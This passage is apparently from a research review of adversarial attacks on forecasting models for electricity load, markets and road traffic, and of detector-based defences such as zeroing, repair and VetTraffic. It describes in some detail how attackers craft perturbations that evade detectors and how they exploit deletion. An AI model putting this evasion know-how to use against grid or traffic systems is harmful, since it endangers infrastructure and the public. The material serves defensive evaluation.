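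The attack in *INTARG* was not designed to evade the detector. It selects time steps by the width of the forecaster's prediction interval, the range in which the true value should fall. *INTARG* describes the selected steps as moments of high confidence, but its rule picks unusually wide intervals, which normally indicate uncertainty. Its main result is that the selective attack produced up to 2.42 times the error of the other attack. This is harder to interpret because the study measured error only at the attacked steps, and the steps with wide intervals may have been harder to predict anyway.

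### Filters in financial forecasting

There seem to be no direct tests of zeroing in finance or on general forecasting benchmarks. But according to *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020), some trading systems filter incoming market data and ignore abnormal changes, partly because software bugs and mistaken orders often produce them.

Nehemya and colleagues designed an attack on models that predict whether a share price will rise or fall within five minutes. Prices move too fast for the attacker to calculate a new perturbation each time, so the attacker prepares one in advance from old data and adds it to the live feed. The attacker expects a filter and keeps the perturbation small, but doesn't fit it to any particular detector's threshold.

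A learned filter did badly in *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025). The attacks altered past share prices to change the slope of a 20-day forecast, and they were aimed only at the forecaster. The filter, a neural network, only classified inputs as real or altered. Its accuracy was 57% and its specificity 28%. If the paper counts altered inputs as the negative class, the filter caught just over a quarter of them.

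The shortened-input detector did better on the exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* reports that the attack raised the MAE from 0.125 to 0.396, and that the detector missed 2.9% of attacked windows and flagged 2.9% of clean ones. Here too, the detector only flagged windows, and the attack was not designed to evade it.

### Ordinary and detector-aware attacks in the same study

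A filter's performance against ordinary attacks is easier to judge when researchers also test it against attacks designed to evade it. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) did this for industrial anomaly detectors, which look for faults or intrusions rather than make forecasts. Attacks reduced one detector's accuracy to 28.84%, and adding a rule checker to catch the altered data raised it to 86.11%. When the researchers had the attack search for values that also satisfied the rules, accuracy fell to 39.56%, which erased most of the improvement.

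*TimeGuard* (2026) had a better result with a different kind of defence, which protects a traffic forecaster during training instead of filtering its inputs at forecast time. During training, an attacker may plant examples that teach the forecaster to produce a chosen forecast in response to a hidden signal. Without a defence, forecasts differed from the attacker's target by an average of 14.2 under the ordinary attack and 15.3 under one adapted to the defence. With *TimeGuard*, forecasts under the adapted attack were twice as far from the target, at 30.6. The developers designed the adapted attack themselves, and a stronger one may exist.

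### Ten detectors for image classifiers

Image researchers had already learned that testing a detector against attacks not designed to fool it can be misleading. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten recent methods for detecting altered images. They first attacked the classifier alone, then designed attacks to fool both the classifier and the detector. The table shows three results on images of handwritten digits. Distortion measures how much the attack changed the image. It averaged 2.05 when there was no detector.

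| Detection method | Ordinary attacks detected | Success of detector-aware attacks | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra category for altered images | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Checking whether answers vary when parts of the classifier are randomly switched off | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The first two methods detected almost every ordinary attack, but attacks designed to evade them succeeded every time with only slightly larger changes to the input. The third method forced the attacker to make much larger changes, and Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction.

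Their first detector-aware attack on this third method failed because the method still detected 60% of the altered images. They looked for what was wrong with the attack, then designed a new one to fool many random versions of the classifier at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. The shortened-input detector for forecasts also relies on random choices and on agreement between several outputs, so a similar attack would be a natural test of it.

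Some detectors had learned a quirk of the data. One seemed to work because the border pixels in the digit images are almost always zero, and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On colour photographs, which have no such border, the method found no difference between clean and altered images.

Detection also depended on the strength of the ordinary attack. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner tested it on a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade it, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. They advised researchers not to rely only on the fast one-step attack, the kind used in the solar study. They also recommended reporting the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate, because a detector can have high accuracy and still flag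 many clean inputs.

Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended classifier on each half, and designed an attack using only one of the classifiers. The attack also fooled the other classifier 98% of the time. Keeping a threshold secret may therefore give little protection if an attacker can train a similar detector.

Later evaluations mostly supported these findings. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examined filters that delete unusual examples before a model is trained. Deleting examples is closer to zeroing inputs than raising an alarm is, although these filters act on training data. The attack treats the filter as a constraint and plants only examples that look normal enough to be kept. These examples also influence what counts as normal, because the defender fits the filter to data that already contain them.

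The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke two years later also included some detectors. According to a theoretical study that Ilbert and Zhang cite, detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. This is a reason not to treat detection as an easy way around the original problem, although it doesn't set a limit for forecasters. A forecast, unlike a classification, can be slightly wrong without much harm, so an undetected attack on a forecaster isn't always damaging.

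Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, tested image defences that repair inputs with a denoising autoencoder, much like the one used for the Milan phone data. Each defence failed against attacks designed around it, but those attacks were much weaker when the system used a different defence. Mahfuz and colleagues therefore suggest choosing at random among several defences, though they also consider attackers who design a single attack to beat several of them.

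## Electricity demand forecasts: simulated attackers who know the detector

The only published test of zeroing against an attacker who knows the detector seems to be one that Zhou, Li and colleagues ran at Vanderbilt University in 2019, on the simulated network of 109 loads described earlier. An autoencoder flags suspicious meters, using a separate threshold for each, and the system sets the flagged readings to zero before it forecasts the next hour's electricity load. The attacker knows both the forecaster and the detector, controls 30% of the meters and can change each reading by at most 20%.

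### Dropping the changes that the detector flags

The attack builds up its perturbation in 20 steps of about 1% each, just enough to reach the 20% limit. At each step, the attacker uses the forecaster's gradient to find the most influential meters and which way to change their readings. The attacker tries the changes, runs the detector on the result, discards the changes to any flagged meters and keeps the rest. The next step starts from the altered readings.

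In the five-input example, suppose the attacker controls inputs 1 and 3, which have thresholds of 2 and 6, and raises each by 1 per step. After two steps both are at 2, and the forecast has shifted by 1.1. Another step would take input 1 above its threshold, so the attacker leaves it at 2 and keeps raising input 3 until it reaches 6. The final shift is 1.7, the maximum calculated earlier for an attacker with two inputs.

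The hard mask doesn't disrupt this attack because the attacker computes the gradient from the forecaster alone and uses the detector only to check whether an input is flagged.

The attack is less exact against an autoencoder than in the example, because changing one meter's reading can get another meter flagged. The published procedure doesn't run the detector again after discarding the flagged changes, so a few altered meters may still be over their thresholds. In the test, 98% of the altered meters went undetected. When the researchers instead added random noise at the 20% level to 30% of the meters, only 2% of those went undetected. That comparison slightly favours the attacker. If 20% was the standard deviation of the noise, about a third of the random changes were larger than any the attacker could make.

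### What zeroing achieved

The table gives the forecaster's MSE with and without zeroing.

| Attack | Without zeroing | With zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1255 | 0.1287 |
| One large step | 0.5375 | 0.5322 |
| 20 steps, error in either direction | 0.7801 | 0.7606 |
| 20 steps, forecast pushed up | 1.025 | 0.9899 |
| 20 steps, forecast pushed down | 0.4785 | 0.4913 |

Zeroing raised the error on clean data by 2.5% and lowered the error under the main 20-step attack by the same percentage. The forecaster's error under that attack was still about six times as high as on clean data. Both changes were small because each meter's threshold is set at its largest training error, so the detector rarely flags a clean reading, but an attacker can alter readings considerably without being flagged.

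When the attacker pushed the forecast down, zeroing made the error slightly worse. This may be because a zero meant no load, so each zeroed reading lowered the forecast further. That would also explain why zeroing helped most against the upward attack. However, this is a guess, because Zhou, Li and colleagues don't say whether they standardised the readings.

The table doesn't clearly include a test of zeroing against an attacker who ignores the detector. Such a test would show whether zeroing fails only against attackers who know the detector or does little against any attacker. The published one-step attack doesn't use the detector, and zeroing barely reduced its effect. But the study describes its attackers as concentrating on the undetected meters, so even the one-step attack may have partly accounted for the detector.

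The errors are more useful as ratios than as absolute figures. The study gives them in megavolt-amperes, a unit of power, but the plotted load never exceeds about 1.2 megavolt-amperes. Taken literally, an MSE of 1.025 would mean a typical error about as large as the whole network's load.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues, in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, also expect some false data to get past any detector, so they change the forecaster. During training, they multiply randomly chosen inputs by random factors but keep the true load as the target, so that the forecaster learns to rely less on any one value. This prepares it for false readings in general, but not for a perturbation that an attacker has calculated from the forecaster's gradient.

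### Erasing suspect readings and rebuilding them

A year later the Vanderbilt group, Zhou, Canady and colleagues, built a system that repairs suspect readings instead of zeroing them. The system randomly drops between 5% and 30% of the data in a window, and the autoencoder rebuilds the window from the rest. The detector compares the received readings with the rebuilt ones. The system then erases the suspect readings, and the autoencoder fills them in. The random dropout makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below a threshold, because the rebuilt values change with each pass.

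The system runs this check at three levels of sensitivity. The strictest makes two passes and flags a meter that looks suspicious in either. The middle level makes a single pass. The most lenient makes two passes and flags a meter only if it looks suspicious in both. Suppose a single pass catches a false reading half the time and wrongly flags a clean one 5% of the time. If the passes are independent, the strictest level catches 75% of false readings and flags about 10% of clean ones, while the most lenient catches 25% of false readings and flags 0.25% of clean ones.

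Each of the three levels produces its own forecast, and the system combines them as a weighted sum. Once the true load for the hour is known, the system moves some weight to the level that came closest if the last forecast's error was large and growing. This feedback needs a measurement of the total load that the attacker can't falsify, which could come from a separate meter at the substation but not from adding up the same 109 meters.

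In the next table, "fixed repair" means detection and rebuilding without the hourly adjustment. Each range runs from the best to the worst result across 16 settings, which combine four dropout rates with 20, 40, 60 or 80 rebuilding cycles. Without any defence, the MSE on clean data was 0.126.

| Meters attacked | No defence | Fixed repair | Repair with hourly adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.137 to 0.152 | 0.138 to 0.153 |
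| 20% | 0.311 | 0.138 to 0.211 | 0.139 to 0.308 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.200 to 0.380 | 0.179 to 0.281 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.457 to 0.729 | 0.267 to 0.994 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.759 to 1.090 | 0.455 to 0.876 |

At its best, the system removed most of the damage even when the attacker controlled 40% of the meters. But an operator has to choose the settings before an attack, and a bad choice can be worse than no defence. With 40% of the meters attacked, a 20% dropout rate and 40 cycles gave an MSE of 0.994, against 0.921 without repair. The same settings gave only 0.527 when the attacker controlled 50% of the meters. A stronger attack should not do less damage, so the 0.994 probably reflects an unstable repair process, possibly because the published procedure sets no lower limit on the weights. If a weight becomes negative, the system subtracts part of one forecast from the others.

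A 10% dropout rate with 80 cycles was more dependable. It beat the undefended forecaster at every attack level, with MSEs of 0.147, 0.168, 0.179, 0.267 and 0.455. The test covered only 216 hours. The study also reports a single figure for each setting, so it does not show how much the random dropout alone would change the results.

These figures also depend on an attack that doesn't seem to account for the random dropout in the repair. Zhou, Canady and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the forecaster and the detector and discards exposed changes, as in 2019, but they don't describe one who allows for the dropout. The undefended error is the same at all four dropout rates except for one figure, which differs by 0.002. An attacker who redesigned the perturbation for each rate would probably have produced a different undefended error each time.

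An attacker could adapt to the random repair by simulating many dropouts and keeping only the changes that usually pass, much as Carlini and Wagner did against a randomised image detector. The changes would probably have to be smaller, but only a test would show how much smaller.

The attack may also have been weak. With 30% of the meters attacked, the undefended forecaster's MSE was 0.538. That matches the result of the one-step attack from 2019 (0.5375) and is well below that of the 20-step attack (0.7801), although the 2020 study describes its attack as iterative. The two studies' forecasters differ slightly in their final layers, which might explain some of the gap.

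How much the repair worsens forecasts on unattacked data is also unknown, because the results include no such test. The closest evidence comes from the tests with 10% of the meters attacked, where the MSE after repair was between 0.137 and 0.153, or 9% to 21% above the clean figure. That increase combines the error caused by false alarms with any damage from the attack that the repair failed to remove.

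### Choosing measurements at random

*Design of Load Forecast Systems Resilient Against Cyber-Attacks* (Barreto and Koutsoukos, 2019), another Vanderbilt study, applies randomness to the forecaster's inputs and uses no detector. Its attacker is a power generator that falsifies meter readings for profit. A utility buys its forecast demand a day ahead and makes up any shortfall on the real-time market. Suppose the forecast is 40 megawatt-hours, the true demand is 42, and power costs $50 per megawatt-hour a day ahead but $70 in real time. The utility then pays $40 more than it would have with a correct forecast, and that money goes to the generators.

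The operator moves first in this game, by setting the probability of using each meter. The attacker sees those probabilities and chooses which meters to falsify, but doesn't know which ones the operator will draw. Suppose the operator uses 50 of 100 meters on average and the attacker can falsify 20. If the operator always uses 20 particular meters and draws the other 30 at random, the attacker falsifies those 20, and all of them reach the forecaster. If every meter has the same 50% chance, an average of 10 false meters reach it, whichever ones the attacker picks. Equal probabilities therefore minimise the expected number of false meters in use:

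(meters used × meters attacked) / total meters

Dividing this by the number of meters used gives the share that are false, which is still 20%. For many forecasters, this share matters more than the number of false meters. Suppose the operator in the four-meter town draws two meters at random and doubles their sum to estimate the total. Adding 6 megawatts to meter B now shifts the forecast by 12.6 megawatts when B is drawn, which is half the time, and by nothing otherwise. The average shift is 6.3 megawatts, the same as when the operator used all four meters.

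Barreto and Koutsoukos call equal probabilities near-optimal, assuming that damage depends only on the number of false meters in use and that each additional one adds less damage than the last. They acknowledge that the defence can fail if forecasters with fewer inputs are more sensitive to each input.

The operator can't train a forecaster for every possible selection, because there are about 10³² ways to choose 55 inputs out of 110. The researchers instead divided the meters into fixed groups, trained a model for each selection of groups and combined the models' forecasts. Every meter then contributes to every forecast, so the attacker no longer has to guess which meters the operator will use. The experiments therefore tested the effect of splitting the forecast among several models more than the effect of unpredictability.

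They compared a single model with three pairs of models, in which each model saw half the meters:

| Task of each model in the pair | Damage compared with a single model |
|---|---|
| Predict the total load; average the two results | Larger |
| Predict half the total load; add the results | Larger |
| Predict the load of its own meters; add the results | Smaller |

The first two pairs had to estimate the load at meters whose readings they didn't receive, which may have made them more sensitive to the readings they did receive. In the third pair, a false reading mainly distorts the forecast for its own half of the network. This pair had the highest MAE of the four versions on clean data, at 0.075 megavolt-amperes. Error on clean data grew as the researchers gave each model fewer meters, though they considered the increase small. They concluded that forecasting each load separately gave the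 best protection.

The attacker knew the design and used the combined models' average gradient, so this test was fairer than the one for the random repair. But the attacker had to add the same false amount to every compromised meter and repeat it every 24 hours. This keeps each false reading consistent across overlapping windows, unlike in many later attacks, but rules out the most damaging combinations of changes. The attacker also had no threshold to stay below.

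### Recent tests on load forecasts

Newer defences also mostly repair the data. Kamilin and Yamaguchi (2025), in *Stackade Ensemble Learning for Resilient Forecasting*, forecast New York City's load an hour ahead when readings may be missing, falsified or affected by a change of season. One network fills the gaps and another corrects suspected perturbations. Several forecasting models then receive the data from before and after a correction, so they can allow for mistakes in the repair, and a final network combines their forecasts.

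When all three problems occurred together, this design lowered the MAE by about 30% compared with a system that made the same corrections but passed only the corrected data to the forecaster. The attacks came from a separate substitute forecaster and did not target the correction networks. Both systems had an MAE of 41.7 megawatts on clean winter data because they used the same ordinary forecaster there, so this figure doesn't show how the corrections affect accuracy on clean data.

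The most recent test is of Shi and colleagues' November 2026 defence for electricity forecasts, which judges whole windows and smooths the ones it rejects. They tested it against one attack that queries the forecaster to find damaging changes and another that uses a network originally designed to generate realistic anomalies. The study doesn't describe either attack as using the attacker's partial knowledge of the defence.

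The detector's best version had an F1 score above 0.91 on all three datasets. In a comparison of ways to combine its six networks' judgements, the chosen method wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean windows. The table shows the damage to the forecasts before and after the repair, measured as the squared distance from the forecast for clean inputs, relative to how much that clean forecast varies.

| Data | Attack | TimesFM | TimeLLM |
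|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern United States | Queries | 0.66 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.42 |
| Eastern United States | Generated anomalies | 1.28 → 1.00 | 10.42 → 1.14 |
| Romania | Queries | 0.52 → 0.47 | 1.19 → 0.72 |
| Romania | Generated anomalies | 1.11 → 0.96 | 5.42 → 0.63 |

A flat line at the clean forecast's average would score 1. Several of the repaired forecasts score close to that, so a forecast can improve by a large percentage and still be poor. The repaired input windows in these four cases scored between 1.58 and 1.92 on the same measure, so they were further from the true readings than a flat line at each clean window's average would have been, although an operator under attack wouldn't know that average exactly. Windows with very little variation can also inflate these scores.

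To limit the harm when the detector rejects a clean window by mistake, the system smooths a rejected window only if the customer's history contains a similar one. Otherwise it uses a persistence forecast, which carries recent load forward. As in the weather records, the defence was least reliable when conditions were unusual. Smoothing made the forecast noticeably worse for 2.1% of repaired windows in ordinary conditions and 9.7% during rare events, when only 55% of rejected windows had a close enough match to be repaired.

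Attackers can also distort a load forecast through its weather inputs. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who alters a few external inputs and can query the forecasting model but cannot see inside it. After a blackout, operators use load forecasts to decide which areas to reconnect. If the forecast is wrong, the actual load may make the plan unworkable, and the restoration can fail.

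### Attacks that withhold data

An attacker can also block readings instead of falsifying them. This may be easier, because the attacker doesn't need to send convincing replacements. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) tests such attacks on a small neural network that forecasts a city's hourly load. The attacker can block up to six weather inputs, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed, but not the date and time, which the operator already knows.

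The formula for zeroing, x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·r, applies here too, but the attacker chooses the mask m, looking for the one that moves the forecast furthest in the desired direction. The operator chooses only the fill value r, which is either zero or each input's average.

To find it, Xu and Teng describe each unit in their network with a yes-or-no variable, since a unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. This turns the search into a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. With six inputs there are only 64 masks, so the attacker could have tried them all. The method becomes useful with more inputs, because each one doubles the number of masks.

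Blocking more inputs doesn't always do more damage. Suppose the readings in the five-input example contribute 0.60, −0.30, 0.30, −0.30 and 0.05 to the forecast, for a total of 0.35. An attacker who wants a low forecast blocks the three positive contributions, which lowers the forecast to −0.60. Blocking all five would lower it only to zero. Similarly, Xu and Teng found that when the attacker could block all six weather inputs to lower the forecast, most of the worst attacks blocked just three. For a few hours in the data, no mask could lower the forecast.

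Filling the gaps with zeros led to larger deviations than filling them with averages. The researchers had scaled the weather data to between 0 and 1, so a zero probably stood for the lowest value in the data. A missing temperature replaced with a zero would then look like the coldest hour in four years, whereas one replaced with the average would look ordinary.

Withholding data could do as much damage as falsifying it. When the attacker wanted to raise the forecast, blocking inputs moved it about as far as altering them by up to 10% of their range. When the attacker wanted to lower it, blocking inputs, which the operator then replaced with averages, lowered it more than any falsification attack in the comparison.

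Adversarial training generally cut the median deviation under attack by more than half. In each training round, the researchers found the masks that raised and lowered each forecast the most, then trained the network on those cases and on the complete data. The average percentage error on complete test data rose moderately, from 6.07% to 6.95% with zeros as the fill value and to 6.88% with averages. The network trained with zeros also performed better on average-filled gaps than the network trained with averages, perhaps because its training problem was harder.

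### When the defence creates the gaps

When a defence zeroes flagged readings, an attacker who can falsify readings can also withhold them from the forecasting model by getting them flagged on purpose. The attacker can sometimes do the same to honest readings.

Lowering the detector's threshold doesn't stop attackers from getting inputs zeroed on purpose. Suppose an input with a weight of 0.40 reads 3 every evening, in standardised units, and the detector expects 3. With a threshold of 2, an attacker can move the forecast by up to 0.8 without being flagged, or by 1.2 by getting the reading zeroed. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces the largest unflagged shift to 0.4, but zeroing still moves the forecast by 1.2. A stricter detector therefore gives attackers more reason to trigger it deliberately, although the flags do warn the operator that something is wrong.

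The 2019 attack at Vanderbilt never triggered a deletion on purpose, because it discarded every change that the detector flagged. The MSE of 0.7606 with zeroing may therefore not be the worst case. For each meter, a stronger attacker would either stay below the threshold or trigger a deletion, whichever did more damage. None of the load-forecasting studies described here tested that combination.

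An operator who uses zeroing should at least train the forecaster on data with damaging gaps, as Xu and Teng did. But their exact search for those gaps is slow. One pass through the data took 1.7 minutes for a network with only 70 hidden units, even with parallel computing. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, use a faster approximation for wind power. At each step, they delete the input whose removal increases the error most, and they stop when they reach a limit or the error stops rising.

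Their forecaster also replaces each missing reading with a zero, but it receives the mask too and adjusts its weights according to which readings are missing. Suppose two sensors always agree, and each has a weight of 0.5. When one is missing, the forecaster can raise the other's weight to 1, so the zero does no harm. With 24 inputs, there are almost 17 million possible combinations of missing readings, too many to train a model for each. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to divide the combinations into ten groups, each with its own weights.

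They compared this with the industry's usual method, which repeats the last available value. The two did about equally well when readings were missing for a single 15-minute period, but the adaptive forecaster was clearly better when gaps lasted longer. In the hardest test, about two thirds of the measurements were missing at any time. With complete data, the linear version's error was 2.6% for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and 16.7% for forecasts four hours ahead. The missing measurements raised the first error by about 5.6 percentage points but the second by only 1.7.

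In these comparisons, readings went missing at random, and nobody falsified the rest. Adjusting the weights could help an attacker who causes some readings to be deleted and falsifies others. If a false reading from one of the two sensors gets the true reading from the other flagged and deleted, the forecaster doubles the weight of the false reading, which doubles the largest shift the attacker can cause through that sensor without being flagged.

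## Road traffic forecasts: using suspicion without deleting readings

A defence can keep a flagged reading and use a suspicion score to set how much the forecaster relies on it, rather than deleting it. Zhang built a defence of this kind for road traffic, VetTraffic, and tested it in July 2026 against an attack that imitates a traffic jam.

### An attack shaped like congestion

Most earlier attacks on traffic forecasters are designed to raise the average error across a whole road network. Zhang's attacker has a local goal, such as making one route look slow so that a navigation service sends drivers elsewhere. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) also warns that false data could reroute enough vehicles to cause gridlock.

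The target is a corridor of five connected sensors. The attacker looks for false readings that minimise

(gap between the forecast and a jam) + 0.02·(total change) + 1.0·(mismatch with neighbours) + 0.3·(abruptness)

The first term counts only the forecasts for the five target sensors. The second discourages the attacker from altering more than necessary. The third adds up the differences between each sensor's reading and the average of its neighbours on the road. The fourth adds up |xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂| over time, which is zero when speed changes at a steady rate. For example, readings of 68, 64 and 60 miles per hour (mph) score 0, while 68, 68 and 58 score 10. Only the hardware's range limits the size of a change.

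Suppose every sensor along a straight road reads 68 mph. If an attacker lowers one of them to 59, it reads 9 mph below the average of its two neighbours. If the attacker instead sets five sensors in a row to 65, 62, 59, 62 and 65, the middle one is only 3 mph below its neighbours' average and the other four match theirs exactly. The false slowdown is just as deep and the largest mismatch is a third of the size, but the attacker has to alter five sensors instead of one.

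By default, this attack alters the five sensors in the corridor and every sensor directly connected to them, although Zhang's attacker is supposed to control only a few sensors. In some tests, it also alters sensors two or three connections away.

The attacker may not need much inside knowledge. In tests of a simpler attack with a size limit, perturbations calculated on one forecaster also worsened other forecasters' predictions, though less than white-box attacks did. Attacking the sensors with the most road connections, which a public map can show, did the most damage in three of four tests, but attacking randomly chosen sensors did more in the fourth.

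An operator who watches only the average error across the network could miss a corridor forecast that has become useless. On PEMS-BAY, which has 325 sensors, the attack raised the corridor error of the Graph WaveNet forecaster to an MAE of 41.1 mph, compared with about 1.9 on clean data. If the other 320 forecasts kept an error of 1.9, the network average would rise only to 2.5. The simpler attack raised the corridor error to 6.1, which would leave the average below 2.0.

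### How VetTraffic uses the suspicion score

The detector compares each sensor's reading with the average reading upstream and the average downstream, and checks how abruptly it changes over time. A small neural network turns these comparisons into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An adapter, another small network, then takes the score, the reading, the neighbours' average and the residuals, and calculates a correction c. The forecaster receives

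x′ = x + c

Zhang describes this as giving the forecaster an extra input while keeping the raw reading. The formula is less clear-cut, because the forecaster receives the reading and the correction as a single sum. Suppose the adapter learned the rule c = s·(n − x), where s is the suspicion score and n is the neighbours' average. The forecaster would then receive

x′ = (1 − s)·x + s·n

This is the general masking formula with a mask of 1 − s, so a score of 1 would replace the reading entirely. VetTraffic doesn't have to follow that rule. It learns the correction during training, and a suspicious reading can keep part of its influence.

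Zhang starts with a forecaster adversarially trained on the congestion-shaped attack, freezes it, and trains only the detector and adapter. The training data are clean data and new attacks calculated through the whole system. At first the adapter always outputs zero, so the system behaves like the frozen forecaster. Zhang keeps the version with the lowest error on attacked validation data.

According to Zhang, VetTraffic loses almost no accuracy on clean data, but the published tables don't give its error on that data. Starting the adapter at zero doesn't guarantee a small loss, because training also changes how the adapter handles clean readings, and Zhang chose the final version by its error under attack. The frozen forecaster may also have lost some accuracy on clean data during its own adversarial training, and comparing VetTraffic with that forecaster alone would miss this loss.

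### The argument against overwriting

Zhang gives two reasons not to overwrite suspicious readings with an estimate from neighbouring sensors. Overwriting discards the original reading, which may be genuine, and it fails when the attacker has also falsified the neighbours. The five-sensor example shows the second problem. Replacing the middle reading of 59 with its neighbours' average gives 62, when the true speed is 68. Replacing either reading of 62 in the same way changes nothing, because its neighbours also average 62.

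The second objection doesn't apply to zeroing, which uses no neighbouring readings. If speeds are standardised, a zero stands for the average speed, which is about 63 mph in PEMS04. On a road with that average, zeroing could help in this example, because 63 is closer to the true 68 than the false 59 is. But with raw speeds, a zero would mean stationary traffic, so an attacker could fake the jam just by triggering the detector.

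*More Robust ITS*, a web page on making traffic forecasting more robust, also warns against filtering. It argues that image classifiers can work with simplified inputs, but that filtering could seriously harm a forecaster's accuracy. Zhang's experiments don't settle whether it would, because the tables compare VetTraffic only with an undefended forecaster and two kinds of adversarial training, not with a system that overwrites or zeroes flagged readings.

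Zhang did compare zeros with estimates on the attacker's side. An attacker who can see only some of the sensors has to fill in the missing readings before planning the attack, and estimates from neighbouring sensors led to stronger attacks than zeros. This suggests that the estimates were closer to the real traffic, but the neighbouring readings had not been tampered with, and a defender can't count on that.

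### Results against adversarial training

One of the two adversarially trained forecasters in the comparison uses the method from *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (2023), which trains on size-limited attacks and keeps changing which sensors they alter. The other trained on the congestion-shaped attack itself. The table shows the corridor MAE for eight of the 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset. Errors are in mph, except for PEMS04, which is in vehicles per five minutes. The clean figures are for undefended forecasters and come from a separate test.

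| Forecaster and data | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Trained on size-limited attacks | Trained on this attack | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.9 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 4.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| STGCN, PEMS04 | 7.1 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 3.8 | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
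| STTN, METR-LA | 4.7 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STTN, PEMS04 | 6.5 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 6.5 | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |

VetTraffic beat training on the same attack in 13 of the 15 combinations, tied in one and did slightly worse in one, with a median improvement of about 12%. For STTN on PEMS04, training on size-limited attacks worked better than either, so VetTraffic beat both alternatives in 12 combinations. Zhang repeated only three combinations with different random seeds, and the advantage was stable in those.

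Most of the protection came from the adversarial training that VetTraffic builds on. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, that training removed 26.8 mph of error and VetTraffic removed another 2.4. The remaining error was still about six times the clean figure, and across all 15 combinations it ranged from 2.6 to 13 times.

Some of the undefended model's errors are so large that simply limiting its forecasts to plausible speeds would reduce them without a detector. An average error of 105 mph, for example, means the model was predicting impossible speeds, either negative or far above any driven on these roads.

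Zhang also tested which parts of the defence mattered, and most of the benefit seems to come from the suspicion score. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, giving the adapter only this score reduced the error from 14.2 to 12.4, and adding the neighbours' average and the residuals reduced it to 11.8. In the other two combinations tested, the score alone did slightly better than the full set of evidence.

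The defence also faced wider versions of the attack than it had trained on:

| Reach of the attack beyond the corridor | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY: trained on this attack | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY: VetTraffic | STGCN, PEMS-BAY: trained on this attack | STGCN, PEMS-BAY: VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 connection | 14.4 | 11.7 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| 2 connections | 16.1 | 13.2 | 25.6 | 22.3 |
| 3 connections | 18.8 | 15.3 | 34.8 | 32.8 |

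Zhang concludes that VetTraffic's advantage grows as the attack differs more from what VetTraffic trained on. With Graph WaveNet, the advantage grows in mph but stays at about 18% in relative terms. With STGCN, it grows and then shrinks. VetTraffic remains the better choice with both models, but its error with STGCN rises from 12.6 to 32.8 as the attack spreads.

### Can a harmful attack stay unflagged?

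In the main tests, the attacker calculates the perturbation through the whole system, including the detector. Zhang then made the attacker reduce the suspicion score as well. This raised VetTraffic's error for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6, which removed about three quarters of its advantage over adversarial training alone. The error was still slightly below the 14.2 from adversarial training alone. Zhang reports this test only for this combination.

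Zhang's explanation is that an injection strong enough to move the forecast will always be flagged, but the results don't establish this. In separate tests, the detector flagged between 62% and 100% of attacks, so it missed more than a third in the worst case. Zhang doesn't report how often it flagged the attack designed to lower suspicion. If it mostly missed that attack, the error of 13.6 contradicts the explanation. If it did flag the attack, the explanation may hold, but the flags prevented little of the damage.

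VetTraffic's error also depends on the length of the attack, rising from 5.1 at 10 steps to 23.8 at 80. Zhang reads the steady rise as a sign that the gradients work and the defence isn't merely misdirecting the attack, which is reasonable. But the main results use 40 steps, and the error kept rising after that, so an attacker who runs more steps could do more damage than those results show. The tables don't include an 80-step attack on the adversarially trained forecaster, so it is unclear whether VetTraffic would keep its lead.

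*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar claim more directly by forcing the attacker to stay below the alarm threshold. The system uses 58 counters to estimate current pedestrian flows across central Melbourne rather than forecast future ones, and its detector only raises alarms. The detector compares the counts with their expected values and checks that the estimated flows obey a conservation rule, under which people who walk into a junction must also walk out, apart from those who enter or leave buildings and stations.

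An attacker who knew the whole system and the threshold could do significant damage without being flagged. The researchers measured damage as the total change in the estimated flows, relative to their normal total. When the attacker controlled one counter, the damage was 9.4% without the conservation rule and 4.3% with it. With twenty counters, it was 62.8% without the rule and about 51% with it. These figures could understate the worst case because the search for the best attack was approximate.

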